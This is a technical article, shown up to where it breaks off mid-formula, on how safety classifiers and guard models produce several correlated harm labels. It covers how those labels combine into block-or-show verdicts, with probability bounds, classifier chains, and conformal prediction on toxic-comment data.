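# Several correlated safety judgements from one evaluator model: output structure, label dependence and combined verdicts

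## What it means for one evaluator to give several judgements

A safety evaluator is a learned model that judges whether a text is acceptable under some policy. The term covers small classifiers, guard models (which screen a language model's prompts or replies against a list of harms), LLM judges (general-purpose language models prompted to grade text) and reward models (which score replies so that training favours better ones). Policies usually name several kinds of harm, so one evaluator often returns several judgements about the same text. A developer then combines these into one decision, such as whether to show or block a reply. The judgements tend to be positively correlated, which affects how reliable the decision is.

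Suppose a student asks a chatbot for a message to a classmate, and the chatbot drafts a few lines that call the classmate worthless and urge her to cut herself. The policy lists four harms: harassment, self-harm, sexual content and illegal weapons. The draft violates the rules on harassment and self-harm. Four evaluators of different design could all get this right and still return quite different things. (The scores below are illustrative.)

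### Four output structures

An evaluator with parallel scores returns one number per harm, all at once, for example 0.92 for harassment, 0.81 for self-harm, 0.02 for sexual content and 0.01 for weapons. OpenAI's moderation model works this way. It returns a score and a yes-or-no flag for each category, plus one flag for the whole text, according to OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026).

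A language model can also write its judgement as a list. *Llama Guard* (Inan, Upasani and colleagues, 2023) describes a Meta guard model trained to write "safe" or "unsafe" on the first line and, if unsafe, the codes of the violated categories on the second. For the message to the classmate, it would write "unsafe", then the codes for harassment and self-harm. Each code depends on what the model has already written, so the method resembles a classifier chain, which predicts labels in sequence. The output includes no score for either code, and Mozilla.ai's software for running the model, documented under the same title, parses the codes and leaves the score field empty. The model does assign a probability to each token it generates, and Inan and colleagues derive a score for the overall verdict from the first token.

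With one answer per call, the evaluator runs four times. Google's ShieldGemma Team (2024), in *ShieldGemma*, put a single policy definition into each prompt and trained the model to answer Yes or No. The score for that policy is

$$p = \frac{e^{LL(\text{Yes})/T} + \alpha}{e^{LL(\text{Yes})/T} + e^{LL(\text{No})/T} + 2\alpha}$$

where $LL$ is the log-likelihood of the word, $T$ is a temperature and a larger $\alpha$ pulls the score towards one half. With $T = 1$ and $\alpha = 0$, the score is simply the probability of Yes as a share of Yes and No together. Four calls might give 0.90, 0.84, 0.02 and 0.01, which looks just like a row of parallel scores, except that no prompt contained the other three definitions. In multi-label classification, the general problem of giving one item several yes-or-no labels, researchers call it binary relevance when each label gets its own prediction from the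 text alone. *Learning Interpretable Rules for Multi-label Classification* (2018) describes it as the simplest and best known approach.

A graph over labels adds explicit links between the judgements. *R2-Guard* (Kang and Li, 2024) starts with a separate score for each category and adds weighted rules, such as "self-harm/instructions" implies "self-harm" and "self-harm" implies "unsafe". Together, the scores and rules assign a probability to every combination of yes and no. Four harms and one "unsafe" variable give $2^5 = 32$ combinations, and the evaluator sums the probabilities of those where "unsafe" is yes. For the message to the classmate, that sum might be 0.96.

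### Labels, verdicts and probabilities

Each yes-or-no judgement is a label. Not every label names a harm. The model in *GLiGuard* (Zaratiana, Newhauser and colleagues, 2026) also judges whether a reply refuses the request and which strategy a jailbreak (a prompt written to get round a model's safeguards) uses.

A combined verdict is a single decision computed from several labels. For harms, the usual rule is "any", meaning that the text is unsafe if at least one label is positive. OpenAI's guardrails documentation defines its overall flag this way. For quality criteria, the rule is often "all", so a reply to a suicidal user might pass only if it gives no methods, takes the person seriously and points to a helpline. Each rule can be restated as the other, since a text is free of all harms exactly when the "any" rule does not mark it unsafe. Developers also write other rules, such as GLiGuard's,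 which changes the verdict on a reply to safe when a refusal is detected.

A score becomes a label once someone picks a threshold. *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models* (2025) describes moderation as estimating the probability that a piece of content violates a policy, then applying a threshold. If all harms share one threshold, the "any" rule amounts to comparing the highest score with that threshold. The ShieldGemma Team and Inan and colleagues both use the maximum over categories as the score for the whole text. In the example, the maximum is 0.92, the score for harassment, but the probability that at least one harm is present may well be higher.

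The figure of 0.92 is a marginal probability: the probability of one label, whatever the others are. A joint probability belongs to a whole combination of labels. For the two harms in the message, an evaluator that could express both kinds might hold these values:

| | Self-harm: yes | Self-harm: no | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Harassment: yes** | 0.78 | 0.14 | 0.92 |
| **Harassment: no** | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.08 |
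| **Total** | 0.81 | 0.19 | 1.00 |

The four inner cells are joint probabilities, and the totals in the margins are marginal probabilities. Parallel scores give only the totals, and many different sets of inner cells fit the same totals.

A score of 0.8 can be read as a probability only if the evaluator is well calibrated, meaning that its stated probabilities agree with observed frequencies. Of all the texts it scores 0.8 for self-harm, about 80% should violate the self-harm policy. OpenAI's developer documentation describes its category scores more loosely, as the model's confidence, and warns that custom policies built on them may need recalibration as the company upgrades the model. A developer who only wants to block the worst texts can tolerate poor calibration, because a threshold works as long as the scores rank texts sensibly, but someone who wants the chance that a text contains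 at least one harm needs calibrated probabilities. A bare list of codes supports neither use, which is why Praharaj and Kasundra (2025) complain in *Token-Level Marginalization for Multi-Label LLM Classifiers* that missing scores for each label hinder thresholding, prioritisation and error analysis.

Three metrics come up often. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of flagged texts that violate the policy) and recall (the share of violating texts that the evaluator flags). The area under the precision-recall curve summarises precision and recall over all thresholds, so it measures how well the scores rank violating texts above the rest. Exact match is the share of texts on which every label is right, and one minus this share is the subset 0/1 loss.

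These measures can give very different results for the same answer. If the evaluator flags the message for harassment but misses the self-harm, the "any" verdict is correct and so are three of the four labels, but the answer fails exact match. *From Multi-label Learning to Cross-Domain Transfer* (2022) draws the same contrast between counting individual wrong labels (the Hamming loss) and requiring the whole combination to be correct. Which measure matters depends on how the labels are used. The missed label is harmless if a developer only blocks replies, but it is a serious error if the developer sends self-harm cases to a crisis team, and an F1 score for safe against unsafe does not show it.

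### Three reasons why judgements correlate

Suppose an evaluator often applies its harassment and self-harm labels together over a month of traffic. This can happen because the harms occur together, because the evaluator makes mistakes, or because of how the developer wrote the request. People often attribute the pattern to "correlated categories" without checking which of these causes produced it.

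Label dependence is correlation among the true labels, meaning that harms occur together more often, or less often, than their separate rates would predict. For example, bullies sometimes urge their victims to hurt themselves, so texts that contain bullying are more likely to encourage self-harm too. The ShieldGemma Team's raters marked 141 examples in the test data as positive for several harms, but this overlap alone doesn't show whether the labels are dependent.

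Some of the dependence between labels comes from how the policy defines them. OpenAI defines "harassment/threatening" as harassment that also includes violence or serious harm, so a text with that label should always have the harassment label too. Definitions can also make labels less likely to occur together. In the taxonomy of Inan and colleagues, an item counts as "Criminal Planning" only if it could not be read as violating any other category, so a positive label there is evidence against all the others.

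Label dependence comes in two forms, and the difference matters for what an evaluator has to represent. *Learning Interpretable Rules for Multi-label Classification* separates unconditional dependence, which holds across a whole collection of texts and may come from a hierarchy of labels, from conditional dependence, which holds for a single text. Messages as explicit as the one to the classmate produce unconditional dependence in a collection, but each leaves the reader in no doubt about either label, so there is no conditional dependence. A reply that consists only of "You know where the bridge is" does produce conditional dependence, because it is both harassment and an incitement to self-harm if it is sincere, and neither if it comes from a chat about a video game map. A careful evaluator might give each label 50%, but those two figures would not show that either both labels apply or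 neither does.

Error dependence is a property of the evaluator, which tends to be wrong on several labels of the same text at once. If the same cruel message were written in slang that was rare in the training data, the evaluator could miss both the insult and the incitement for the same reason. It can also wrongly apply both labels to a page of dialogue from a novel about bullying. Shared misses are the worrying case for an "any" verdict, because a text with two harms should offer two chances to catch it, and a shared miss loses both.

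Error dependence is easy to confuse with label dependence, partly because researchers use the first to estimate the second. *Multi-label Classification using Labels as Hidden Nodes* (2015) describes a way to approximate conditional label dependence by training a model for each label and measuring the dependence among the models' errors. The approximation seems only as good as the models. If each model has used all the relevant information in the text, correlated errors reflect real ambiguity, as in the bridge example. But errors can also be correlated because the models miss the same information, which is likely when a single network computes every label from one internal representation.

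Interference is a change in one judgement caused by the other judgements in the same call. A judge with only the self-harm policy in its prompt answers yes to the message. With the harassment policy alongside, it might answer yes to harassment and no to self-harm, although not a word of the message has changed. In *Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026), a group at Peking University and Tencent give the condition that an ideal judge would meet:

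$$\mathcal{M}(c, R)[r] = \mathcal{M}(c, R')[r] \quad \text{for all } R, R' \text{ that contain } r$$

Here $c$ is the conversation, $r$ is one criterion, and $R$ and $R'$ are any two sets of criteria that include $r$. The verdict on $r$ must not depend on which other criteria are in the set. This condition applies to harm policies just as it does to grading criteria.

Each of these takes different data to detect. Human annotations alone are enough to detect label dependence. Detecting error dependence requires both the annotations and the evaluator's answers for the same texts. Interference requires no annotations, because one can run the same text with a different set of questions, or the same questions in another order, and compare the answers. Separate calls rule out interference but not error dependence, because the same weights process the same text every time. Users of a service that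 always returns its full list of categories cannot check for interference.

Annotations are also imperfect. In *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (Majumdar, Paul and colleagues, 2026), two co-authors labelled each post in a benchmark from the Bluesky platform. Each annotator gave both the overall safe-or-unsafe judgement and the specific harms. This is normal practice, but it can allow halo, where a rater's general impression influences all of their scores.

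### Why developers use one model anyway

Running a separate model for each harm takes a lot of computation, though it might look cleaner. Calling one model separately for each harm still repeats most of the work. *ShieldGemma 2* (2025), which describes the image version of ShieldGemma, notes that the image and part of the prompt stay the same across policies, and recommends caching them. Zaratiana and colleagues go further and compute all their labels in one pass through the network, plus a small calculation for each task. The saving is larger when a judge supplies the reward during training, because it must grade every reply from the model being trained.

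Training data is another reason to have one model give several judgements. Markov, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World*, describe how OpenAI trained one model on five broad categories of harm and three severe subcategories. They sampled production traffic, scored it with the latest version of the model, and sent annotators a mixture of random texts, high-scoring texts and texts scoring near 0.5. The same pipeline serves all eight categories, including harms so rare that random sampling alone would find hardly any examples.

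A single interface is also convenient. OpenAI's developer documentation suggests using the overall flag for a first decision, then the categories and scores for logging, routing or human review. One response includes all of these, and the developer has one model version to track.

When one model gives several judgements that someone will combine, a developer needs to know what the output shows about joint risk and whether the combined verdict can be trusted. Joint risk is the chance that several harms are present at once or that at least one is. Only measurement can establish whether the verdict is trustworthy. The form of the output limits what anyone can learn about joint risk. A row of scores does not determine the joint risk, a list of codes names one combination without a probability, and a graph gives every combination a probability, but only under the rules its designers wrote.

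## When correlation between labels changes the combined verdict

Suppose an evaluator gives a text a probability of 0.4 for harassment and 0.4 for self-harm, and the developer wants to block any text that is more likely than not to contain at least one harm. The two scores alone don't determine whether to block the text, because the chance of at least one harm is 0.64 if the labels are independent and 0.40 if they always occur together. Correlation doesn't always make this much difference, and the developer can work out when it does with simple arithmetic.

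### Limits on the combined probability

Let $p_1, \dots, p_m$ be the marginal probabilities of $m$ labels for one text, and assume for now that they are well calibrated. The probability that at least one label is positive cannot be lower than the largest marginal, because one violation is enough. It cannot be higher than the sum of the marginals either, because the sum counts every case with several harms more than once. So

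$$\max_i p_i \;\le\; P(\text{any}) \;\le\; \min\Big(1, \sum_i p_i\Big)$$

The lower limit applies when the less likely harms occur only alongside the most likely one, as threatening harassment occurs only alongside harassment. The upper limit applies when the harms overlap as little as possible. If the labels are independent, the text is free of all harms with probability $\prod_i (1-p_i)$, so

$$P(\text{any}) = 1 - \prod_i (1-p_i)$$

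For two labels, the marginals and the correlation coefficient $\rho$ together determine the answer:

$$P(\text{both}) = p_1p_2 + \rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}, \qquad P(\text{any}) = p_1 + p_2 - P(\text{both})$$

With both marginals at 0.4, the first formula becomes $0.16 + 0.24\rho$, which gives these values:

| Relation between the labels | $\rho$ | P(both) | P(any) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never together | −0.67 | 0.00 | 0.80 |
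| Independent | 0 | 0.16 | 0.64 |
| Moderately correlated | 0.5 | 0.28 | 0.52 |
| Full overlap | 1 | 0.40 | 0.40 |

With a threshold of 0.5, the developer blocks the text if the labels are independent and shows it if they overlap fully. The verdict changes at a correlation of about 0.58. ShieldGemma and Llama Guard both use the highest score as the score for the whole text, which here gives 0.40, the lower limit. If the scores are read as probabilities, this amounts to assuming full overlap and understates the risk whenever the overlap is less than full. Developers can compensate by using annotated data to choose a lower threshold, but a single threshold can't suit both texts with one raised score and texts with five.

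The range gets wider with more labels. With 14 labels, each at a reassuring 0.05, the chance of at least one harm lies between 0.05 and 0.70, and is 0.51 if the labels are independent. For example, the text might have a 10% chance of being sincere and otherwise be a joke. If it is sincere, each label applies with probability 0.5, independently of the rest, and if it is a joke, none applies. Each marginal is still 0.05, but the chance of at least one harm is now just under 0.10. The correlation between any two labels is only about 0.47, so the chance can fall well below 0.51 even when the labels are far from fully overlapping.

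Small errors in the marginals also add up. If the true probability of each label is 0.03 rather than 0.05, the combined probability under independence is 0.35, so an evaluator that overestimates each label by two percentage points causes the developer to block a text that should pass.

With three or more labels, even a full list of pairwise correlations doesn't determine the chance that at least one label is positive. Suppose three labels each have a 0.5 chance of being positive, and no two are correlated. If all three are independent, the chance of at least one positive is 0.875. If the third label is positive exactly when the first two differ, there are four equally likely outcomes, one with no positives and three with two positives, so the chance is 0.75. If the third is positive exactly when the first two agree, at least one label is always positive.

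Correlation often makes no difference to an "any" verdict, because it can change the verdict only when the threshold lies between the two limits, the maximum score and the sum of the scores. The message to the classmate had scores of 0.92, 0.81, 0.02 and 0.01, so a developer with a threshold of 0.5 blocks it whatever the correlation. At the same threshold, a text whose scores add up to 0.06 always passes. A developer can therefore compute both limits for each text and consider correlation only when the threshold falls between them, which happens when a text has several middling scores or many small ones.

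For "all labels are positive" the limits are

$$\max\Big(0, \sum_i p_i - (m-1)\Big) \;\le\; P(\text{all}) \;\le\; \min_i p_i$$

and independence gives the product of the marginals. Positive correlation makes this verdict more likely. With two labels, it raises "both" by exactly as much as it lowers "any", since the two probabilities always add up to $p_1 + p_2$. In the example with two labels at 0.4, "both" can never reach a threshold of 0.5. With 14 labels at 0.05, the chance that all apply is at most 0.05, and under independence it is practically zero. Quality criteria usually have high probabilities, though, and there the range is wide. If a reply meets each of 14 criteria with probability 0.95, it meets all of them with a probability between 0.30 and 0.95, or 0.49 under independence.

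The same formulas apply to an evaluator's mistakes. Suppose a text contains two harms and the evaluator misses each one 20% of the time. An "any" verdict fails only if the evaluator misses both, which happens 4% of the time if the misses are independent, 12% at a correlation of 0.5 and 20% if they always coincide. But on harmless texts, correlated errors make a wrong verdict less likely. With 14 labels and a false alarm rate of 1% for each, the evaluator wrongly flags 13% of harmless texts if the false alarms are independent, but only 1% if they all fall on the same texts.

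### Dependence within a text and across texts

The correlation in these formulas is the correlation for one particular text, so it is conditional dependence. Labels are conditionally independent if, for every text $x$,

$$P(Y_1, \dots, Y_m \mid x) = P(Y_1 \mid x) \times \dots \times P(Y_m \mid x)$$

and unconditionally independent if the same factorisation holds without $x$. The distinction has practical consequences, because anyone with an annotated dataset can count how often two harms occur together, and that count is the wrong number to put into the formulas.

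*Multi-label Classification using Labels as Hidden Nodes* gives an example in which the input is two bits, with all four combinations equally likely, and the labels are OR, AND and XOR (which is true when exactly one bit is 1). AND is true for a quarter of inputs and XOR for half. If they were independent, both would be true for an eighth of inputs, but they are never true together. However, the two bits determine every label, so no dependence remains once the bits are known.

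Labels can also be conditionally dependent when a dataset shows no correlation between them. The earlier example "You know where the bridge is" violated either both the harassment and self-harm policies or neither. "One of us won't be here tomorrow" could be a threat or a suicide note but is unlikely to be both. Suppose half the texts in a dataset are like the first and half are like the second, and each label has a probability of 0.5 for every text. The two patterns cancel out across the dataset, so the correlation is zero, but the probability of at least one harm is 0.5 for the first kind of text and 1 for the second. If the second text instead had a probability of 0.49 for each label and a 2% chance of being harmless, a developer who compared only the highest score with a threshold of 0.5 would let it through, despite its 98% chance of being harmful.

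A model that scores each label separately can't represent this, but it can reflect the correlations that the text explains. The covariance of two labels across a collection has two parts:

$$\operatorname{Cov}(Y_1, Y_2) = \operatorname{Cov}\big(p_1(X), p_2(X)\big) + \mathbb{E}\big[\operatorname{Cov}(Y_1, Y_2 \mid X)\big]$$

Here $p_1(X)$ and $p_2(X)$ are the correct marginal probabilities for each text. The first part comes from texts that raise or lower both probabilities together, and separate scores capture all of it. They miss only the second part, the average conditional dependence. For example, suppose half the texts have a probability of 0.9 for both labels, the other half have 0.1 for both, and the labels are conditionally independent given the text. Each label is positive half the time, both are positive 41% of the time, and the correlation is 0.64. Two separate scores capture all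 of this correlation, so a strong correlation in the annotations does not by itself show that an evaluator with parallel scores is missing something.

Conditional dependence between labels is also more limited when a text is clearer. For two labels with the same probability $p$, the conditional covariance cannot exceed $p(1-p)$, which is 0.25 at $p = 0.5$ and about 0.01 at $p = 0.99$. The problem is therefore confined to ambiguous texts. But an overconfident evaluator also produces scores near 0 and 1, so extreme scores alone don't prove that a text is clear. Ambiguity also depends on the context given to the evaluator. Including the conversation that led to the message about the bridge may remove the dependence, and may well be easier than modelling it.

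### Average error per label and exact match

Whether an evaluator needs to represent conditional dependence depends on how its users count errors. The Hamming loss is the share of labels that are wrong. For a prediction $\hat{y}$, its expected value is

$$\mathbb{E}[\ell_H] = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} P(Y_i \neq \hat{y}_i \mid x)$$

Hamming loss adds up the errors on individual labels, so the best prediction is to answer yes for each label whose marginal probability exceeds 0.5. If the marginals are correct, information about the other labels can't improve that prediction. For exact match, the best prediction is the most probable combination of labels, and finding it requires the joint distribution, or at least enough of it to identify the peak. *A Flexible Class of Dependence-Aware Multi-Label Loss Functions* (Hüllermeier, Wever and colleagues, 2020) gives the general rule that marginals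 suffice if a loss is a sum of separate losses for each label, while other losses require probabilities of combinations, and exact match can require the whole joint distribution.

Suppose exactly two of three labels apply to a text, and each pair is equally likely. Each label then has a marginal probability of 2/3, so thresholding the marginals at 1/2 assigns all three labels, even though that combination has probability 0.

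| Answer | Expected share of labels wrong | Chance that all three are right |
|---|---|---|
| Yes to all three | 1/3 | 0 |
| Yes to any one pair | 4/9 | 1/3 |

The first answer is better by Hamming loss and the second by exact match. In this example, at least one label always applies and all three never apply together, so the combined verdicts are certain. Someone who had only the marginals and assumed independence would put the probability that at least one label applies at 0.96 and the probability that all three apply at 0.30.

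The same answer is best under both measures if the labels are conditionally independent, because the most probable combination then consists of the most probable value of each label. This is also true if one combination has a probability of more than one half, since every value in that combination then has a marginal of more than one half. All the clear texts meet this second condition. Thresholding marginals therefore reduces exact match only when the best combination has a probability of one half or less, so the loss for any text is at most 0.5.

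Training for exact match can lead to the wrong combined verdict. Hüllermeier and colleagues describe a case with three labels where "yes to all" is the best answer by Hamming loss and "no to all" is the best by exact match. The following probabilities have this property: 0.25 for no harm, 0.24 for each of the three pairs and 0.03 for all three together. "No harm" is the most probable single combination, so an evaluator that is optimal for exact match calls the text safe, even though the chance of at least one harm is 0.75. Each label has a marginal probability of 0.51, so separate thresholds of 0.5 predict all three harms. That combination has a probability of only 0.03, but it gives the right "any" verdict. An "any" verdict depends on the total probability of all the harmful combinations, which neither measure targets directly.

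Some other uses of the labels need only marginals. Dembczyński, Kotłowski and Hüllermeier (2012), in *Consistent Multilabel Ranking through Univariate Loss Minimization*, consider ranking the labels of a text from most to least likely, where the loss counts pairs in the wrong order. For two labels $i$ and $j$, the correct order depends on whether "$i$ but not $j$" is more probable than "$j$ but not $i$". Adding the probability of "both" to each side turns the two quantities into the marginals of $i$ and $j$, so comparing the marginals gives the same answer whatever the dependence. A developer who wants to show a moderator the most likely violation first can therefore ignore correlation. (If some mistakes carry more weight depending on the true labels, the marginals need the same weights.)

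Published results usually include only one of these measures, which leaves a wide range of possible values for the other. The limits from the start of this section give that range, because "at least one label is wrong" is an "any" verdict applied to errors. If an evaluator with 14 labels has an average error of 5% per label, between 5% and 70% of texts have at least one error, so exact match lies between 30% and 95%. Hüllermeier and colleagues criticise both measures as extreme. Hamming loss is often close to zero simply because most labels are rare, and a classifier that always predicts "no" is hard to beat. If 14 harms each occur in 5% of texts, such a classifier gets 95% of labels right but detects none of the harms. Exact match gives a text with one wrong label the same score as a text with 14 wrong labels.

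The choice also affects training. Rapp, Loza Mencía and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Gradient Boosted Multi-label Classification Rules*, use a different training loss for each measure. With true labels $y_k$ coded as +1 or −1 and scores $s_k$, the two losses are

$$\sum_k \log\big(1 + e^{-y_k s_k}\big) \qquad \text{and} \qquad \log\Big(1 + \sum_k e^{-y_k s_k}\Big)$$

The first treats each label separately and suits the Hamming loss. In the second, one badly wrong label dominates the sum, so, as with exact match, improving the others helps little until that label is fixed. Rapp and colleagues expected single-label rules to be enough for Hamming loss on most datasets, and rules that predict several labels at once to be crucial for exact match.

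### Classifier chains

A classifier chain can represent a joint distribution without a separate number for every combination. It uses the chain rule of probability:

$$P(y_1, \dots, y_m \mid x) = P(y_1 \mid x)\prod_{j=2}^{m} P(y_j \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{j-1})$$

Each factor is an ordinary yes-or-no prediction that takes the earlier labels as extra input. In the table of joint probabilities for the message to the classmate, harassment had a probability of 0.92. The probability of self-harm was about 0.85 if harassment applied (0.78 divided by 0.92) and 0.375 if it did not (0.03 divided by 0.08). These three numbers determine all four cells of the table.

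For an "any" verdict, the calculation is cheap even with many labels. The text is safe only if every label is negative, so

$$P(\text{any}) = 1 - \prod_{j=1}^{m} P(y_j = 0 \mid x, \text{all earlier labels } 0)$$

Predicting each label conditional on the earlier ones takes 14 predictions for 14 labels, although there are 16,384 possible combinations. The result is only as good as these conditional probabilities, and few evaluations check whether they are calibrated.

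Finding the most probable combination is harder. The original method is greedy: it fixes each label in turn and never revises it. Poggi and Read (2026), in *Monte Carlo Tree Search for Classifier Chains*, give a three-label example where this fails. The first label is more likely to be yes (0.6) than no (0.4), so the greedy method chooses yes and ends with a combination whose probability is 0.252. The best combination starts with no and has a probability of 0.288, because the later labels are much more certain on that branch. An exhaustive search would find it, but the number of combinations doubles with each label. Other methods sample a limited number of paths. Poggi and Read tested several variants of their own search on seven datasets and report that the best came second on both Hamming score and exact match, so the problem doesn't look settled.

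Greedy chains also propagate errors. If the chain wrongly answers yes to harassment, every later prediction uses that answer as if it were correct. Developers usually train the later classifiers with the correct earlier labels, so those classifiers haven't been trained to handle wrong ones. Poggi and Read compare the result to hallucination in large language models, which also build on their own earlier output and can produce wrong sequences with high confidence. The comparison fits evaluators that write their judgements one after another, whether as a list of harm codes or as answers to rubric criteria.

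In theory the order of the labels makes no difference, because the chain rule holds for every order. In practice it does, because the classifiers only approximate the conditional probabilities. *Multi-label Classification using Labels as Hidden Nodes* includes a test on the OR, AND and XOR problem with logistic regression, a linear method that cannot compute XOR from the two bits:

| Method | Hamming score | Exact match |
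|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers | 0.83 | 0.47 |
| Greedy chain, favourable order | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Greedy chain, unfavourable order | 0.83 | 0.47 |
| Same unfavourable order, exhaustive search | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Separate classifiers with nonlinear features | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The chain succeeds when it can use an earlier answer to work out XOR, which is true exactly when OR is true and AND is not. If XOR comes first, the chain has no earlier answer to use. Exhaustive search fixes this because the later labels can rule out a wrong first guess.

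### The case for separate predictions

The last row of that table matters most for choosing an output structure, because it shows that separate classifiers solve the problem perfectly once they have better features. The labels were conditionally independent. The chain helped only because the linear classifier was weak, and OR and AND served as a kind of hidden layer for it.

*Multi-label Classification using Labels as Hidden Nodes* develops this into a general defence of binary relevance, the method of predicting each label separately. If one person sorts photographs by whether they show beaches and another by whether they show cities, it would be odd for the first to get better at recognising beaches by seeing the second's answers. If that happened, we would suspect that the first person was partly guessing, based on the fact that city photographs rarely show beaches. Similarly, the measured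 dependence between labels varies with the classifier used, so researchers can't find the ideal structure from the data alone. The paper also notes that some methods use hundreds of times more computation to model dependence than to train the final classifier, and that recent methods rarely beat one another by a significant margin.

This argument seems to apply more strongly to language models, which are far more flexible than logistic regression. A strong evaluator should recognise encouragement of self-harm without first deciding whether the text is harassment. If its self-harm score improves a lot when it is also given the harassment answer, it more likely overlooked something in the text. But the argument only concerns accuracy on individual labels. When a text is truly ambiguous, even perfect marginal probabilities don't determine the chance of at least one harm.

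*From Multi-label Learning to Cross-Domain Transfer* points out that joint models still win some comparisons where marginals should be enough. Its author, Jesse Read, looks for explanations other than label dependence. One is that predictions for other labels act as additional features and give the model more capacity, as OR and AND did for XOR. Read even proposes that the outputs of a model trained on an unrelated task could help. *Bayes-Optimal Multilabel Classification via Probabilistic Classifier Chains* also warns that one can't always credit an improvement to label correlations, because many factors affect performance and are hard to isolate.

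Another explanation is a shortage of data. The result that marginals suffice assumes that the marginals are correct, and with few examples they are not. Kharbanda, Gupta and colleagues (2024), in *Learning label-label correlations in Extreme Multi-label Classification via Label Features*, work on problems with hundreds of thousands of labels, most of which have five or fewer positive examples. In one of their datasets, the task is to predict related products from a product's name, with about 131,000 products as labels. They added each label's name to the training data as an input and used co-occurrence counts to set the probabilities of the other labels for it. The share of cases where the model's top-scored label was correct rose from 35.6% to 43.5%. Adding the same names with only their own labels raised it to 37.6%, so most of the gain came from the correlations. The model still scored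 every label separately, and the measure counted only single labels.

Correlation between labels can therefore improve separate scores during training even if the output cannot express it. Harm policies have about a dozen labels rather than 131,000, so gains of this size would be surprising, but information from more common harms could still help with the rarest ones.

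## Toxic-comment classifiers: a separate score and guarantee for each label

The limits on the combined probability depend on each label's score being a correct probability. Most toxic-comment classifiers return one score per label, and research on them covers how far these scores can differ from the true probabilities and what a developer can still guarantee when they do.

### Six overlapping labels

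Much of this research uses comments from Wikipedia talk pages, where editors discuss changes to articles. Google's Jigsaw unit released the data in 2017 with six labels: toxic, severe toxic, obscene, threat, insult and identity hate. Jigsaw described a toxic comment as one rude or unreasonable enough to make people leave a discussion, but published no definitions of the six labels, according to *A Survey of Toxic Comment Classification Methods* (2021). Some labels are far rarer than others. *Generalisation of Cyberbullying Detection* (2020) counts 21,384 toxic comments, 12,140 obscene ones and 11,304 insults, but only 1,962 severely toxic ones and 689 threats.

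The labels overlap heavily. Örnbratt (2025), in the master's thesis *Applying Conformal Prediction for LLM Multi-Label Text Classification*, finds an average of 2.1 labels per toxic comment. Descriptions of the data leave it unclear whether every "severe toxic" comment is also labelled "toxic". *Towards Building a Robust Toxicity Predictor* (2024) calls the four specific labels sub-labels of both "toxic" and "severe toxic", and treats those two as alternatives for comments that fit none of the four. Some harmful comments also lack the "toxic" label. In one part of the data that Örnbratt set aside, about 2,420 comments have at least one label and 2,294 have "toxic", so roughly 5% of the harmful comments have only other labels, such as obscene or insulting.

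For a different dataset with nearly the same labels, *Detecting Harmful Online Conversational Content towards LGBTQIA+ Individuals* (2022) gives full co-occurrence figures, including these:

| Comments with this label | Number | Also toxic | Also severe | Also obscene | Also insult |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | 7,459 | – | 2.5% | 21.3% | 30.1% |
| Severe toxicity | 185 | 100% | – | 100% | 100% |
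| Obscene | 1,590 | 100% | 11.6% | – | 95.1% |
| Threat | 28 | 100% | 46.4% | 82.1% | 89.3% |

In this dataset, every comment labelled "severe toxicity" is also labelled "toxicity", apparently because of a labelling rule. Yet the correlation coefficient between the two labels is only about 0.08, because three quarters of the comments are toxic and fewer than 2% are severely toxic. Someone looking for dependence in a table of correlations could easily miss it.

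If the labels are nested, so that the other harms occur only in toxic comments, the probability that a comment has at least one label equals the probability that it is toxic. *Generalisation of Cyberbullying Detection* counts a Wikipedia comment as positive if it has any of the six labels, which is nearly the same as checking whether it is toxic. Correlation between labels matters more to someone who needs the complete set.

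### Conformal prediction, one label at a time

A score of 0.7 for "insult" comes with no promise about how often the classifier misses insults. Conformal prediction is a way to add one without retraining the classifier. For a single label it works as follows:

1. Train the classifier on one part of the data and hold out another part, the calibration set.
2. For each held-out comment that really is an insult, compute a nonconformity score $\alpha_i = 1 - s_i$, where $s_i$ is the classifier's score for "insult". A high value means that the classifier gave a real insult a low score.
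3. Choose an acceptable error rate $\varepsilon$, called the significance level.
4. For a new comment, compute $\alpha_{\text{new}}$ in the same way and compare it with the $n$ held-out values:

$$q = \frac{|\{i : \alpha_i \ge \alpha_{\text{new}}\}| + 1}{n+1}$$

5. Add "insult" to the comment's set of labels if $q > \varepsilon$.

This amounts to a threshold on the score. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the comment gets the label unless its score falls in roughly the lowest tenth of the held-out insults' scores. If the new comment is an insult from the same source as the held-out ones, its score is equally likely to rank anywhere among theirs, so it misses the label at most 10% of the time. This holds even if the scores are uncalibrated or the classifier is poor, but a poor classifier gets a low threshold and applies the label to too many comments.

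The guarantee therefore limits missed insults but not false alarms. It holds on average over all insults, so the miss rate could be much higher for sarcastic ones. It also assumes that the held-out and new comments are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. Örnbratt notes that new slurs and shifting annotation standards can break this assumption, and suggests recalibrating periodically on recent data.

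Örnbratt and Hallberg Szabadváry (2025), in *Conformal LLM Multi-label Text Classification with Binary Relevance Approach*, applied the method to each label of the Wikipedia data separately. In the thesis, Örnbratt fine-tuned BERT, a language model from 2018, using two splits of 159,571 comments. One split used 60% for training and 15% for calibration, and the other used 20% for training and 60% for calibration. Both had the same test set. He added a seventh label, "non-toxic", to comments with none of the six harms, and tried significance levels from 0.001 to 0.5.

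The extra label makes some uncertainty visible. A set that contains both "non-toxic" and "insult" contradicts itself, so the system can send the comment to a moderator. It can do the same with an empty set, in which every label fell below its threshold. With the larger training set, empty sets first appeared at a significance level of 0.05, which was also about where the predicted sets overlapped most with the true ones. At 0.2, both models produced many empty sets. At 0.01, the model with less training data sometimes returned all seven labels, and its sets were 0.2 labels larger on average, even though it had more calibration data.

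Rare labels limit what the method can promise. The 10% in the argument above is an average over possible calibration sets, and an unlucky set can give a worse rate. To allow for this, Örnbratt used the bound

$$E = \varepsilon + \sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2h}}$$

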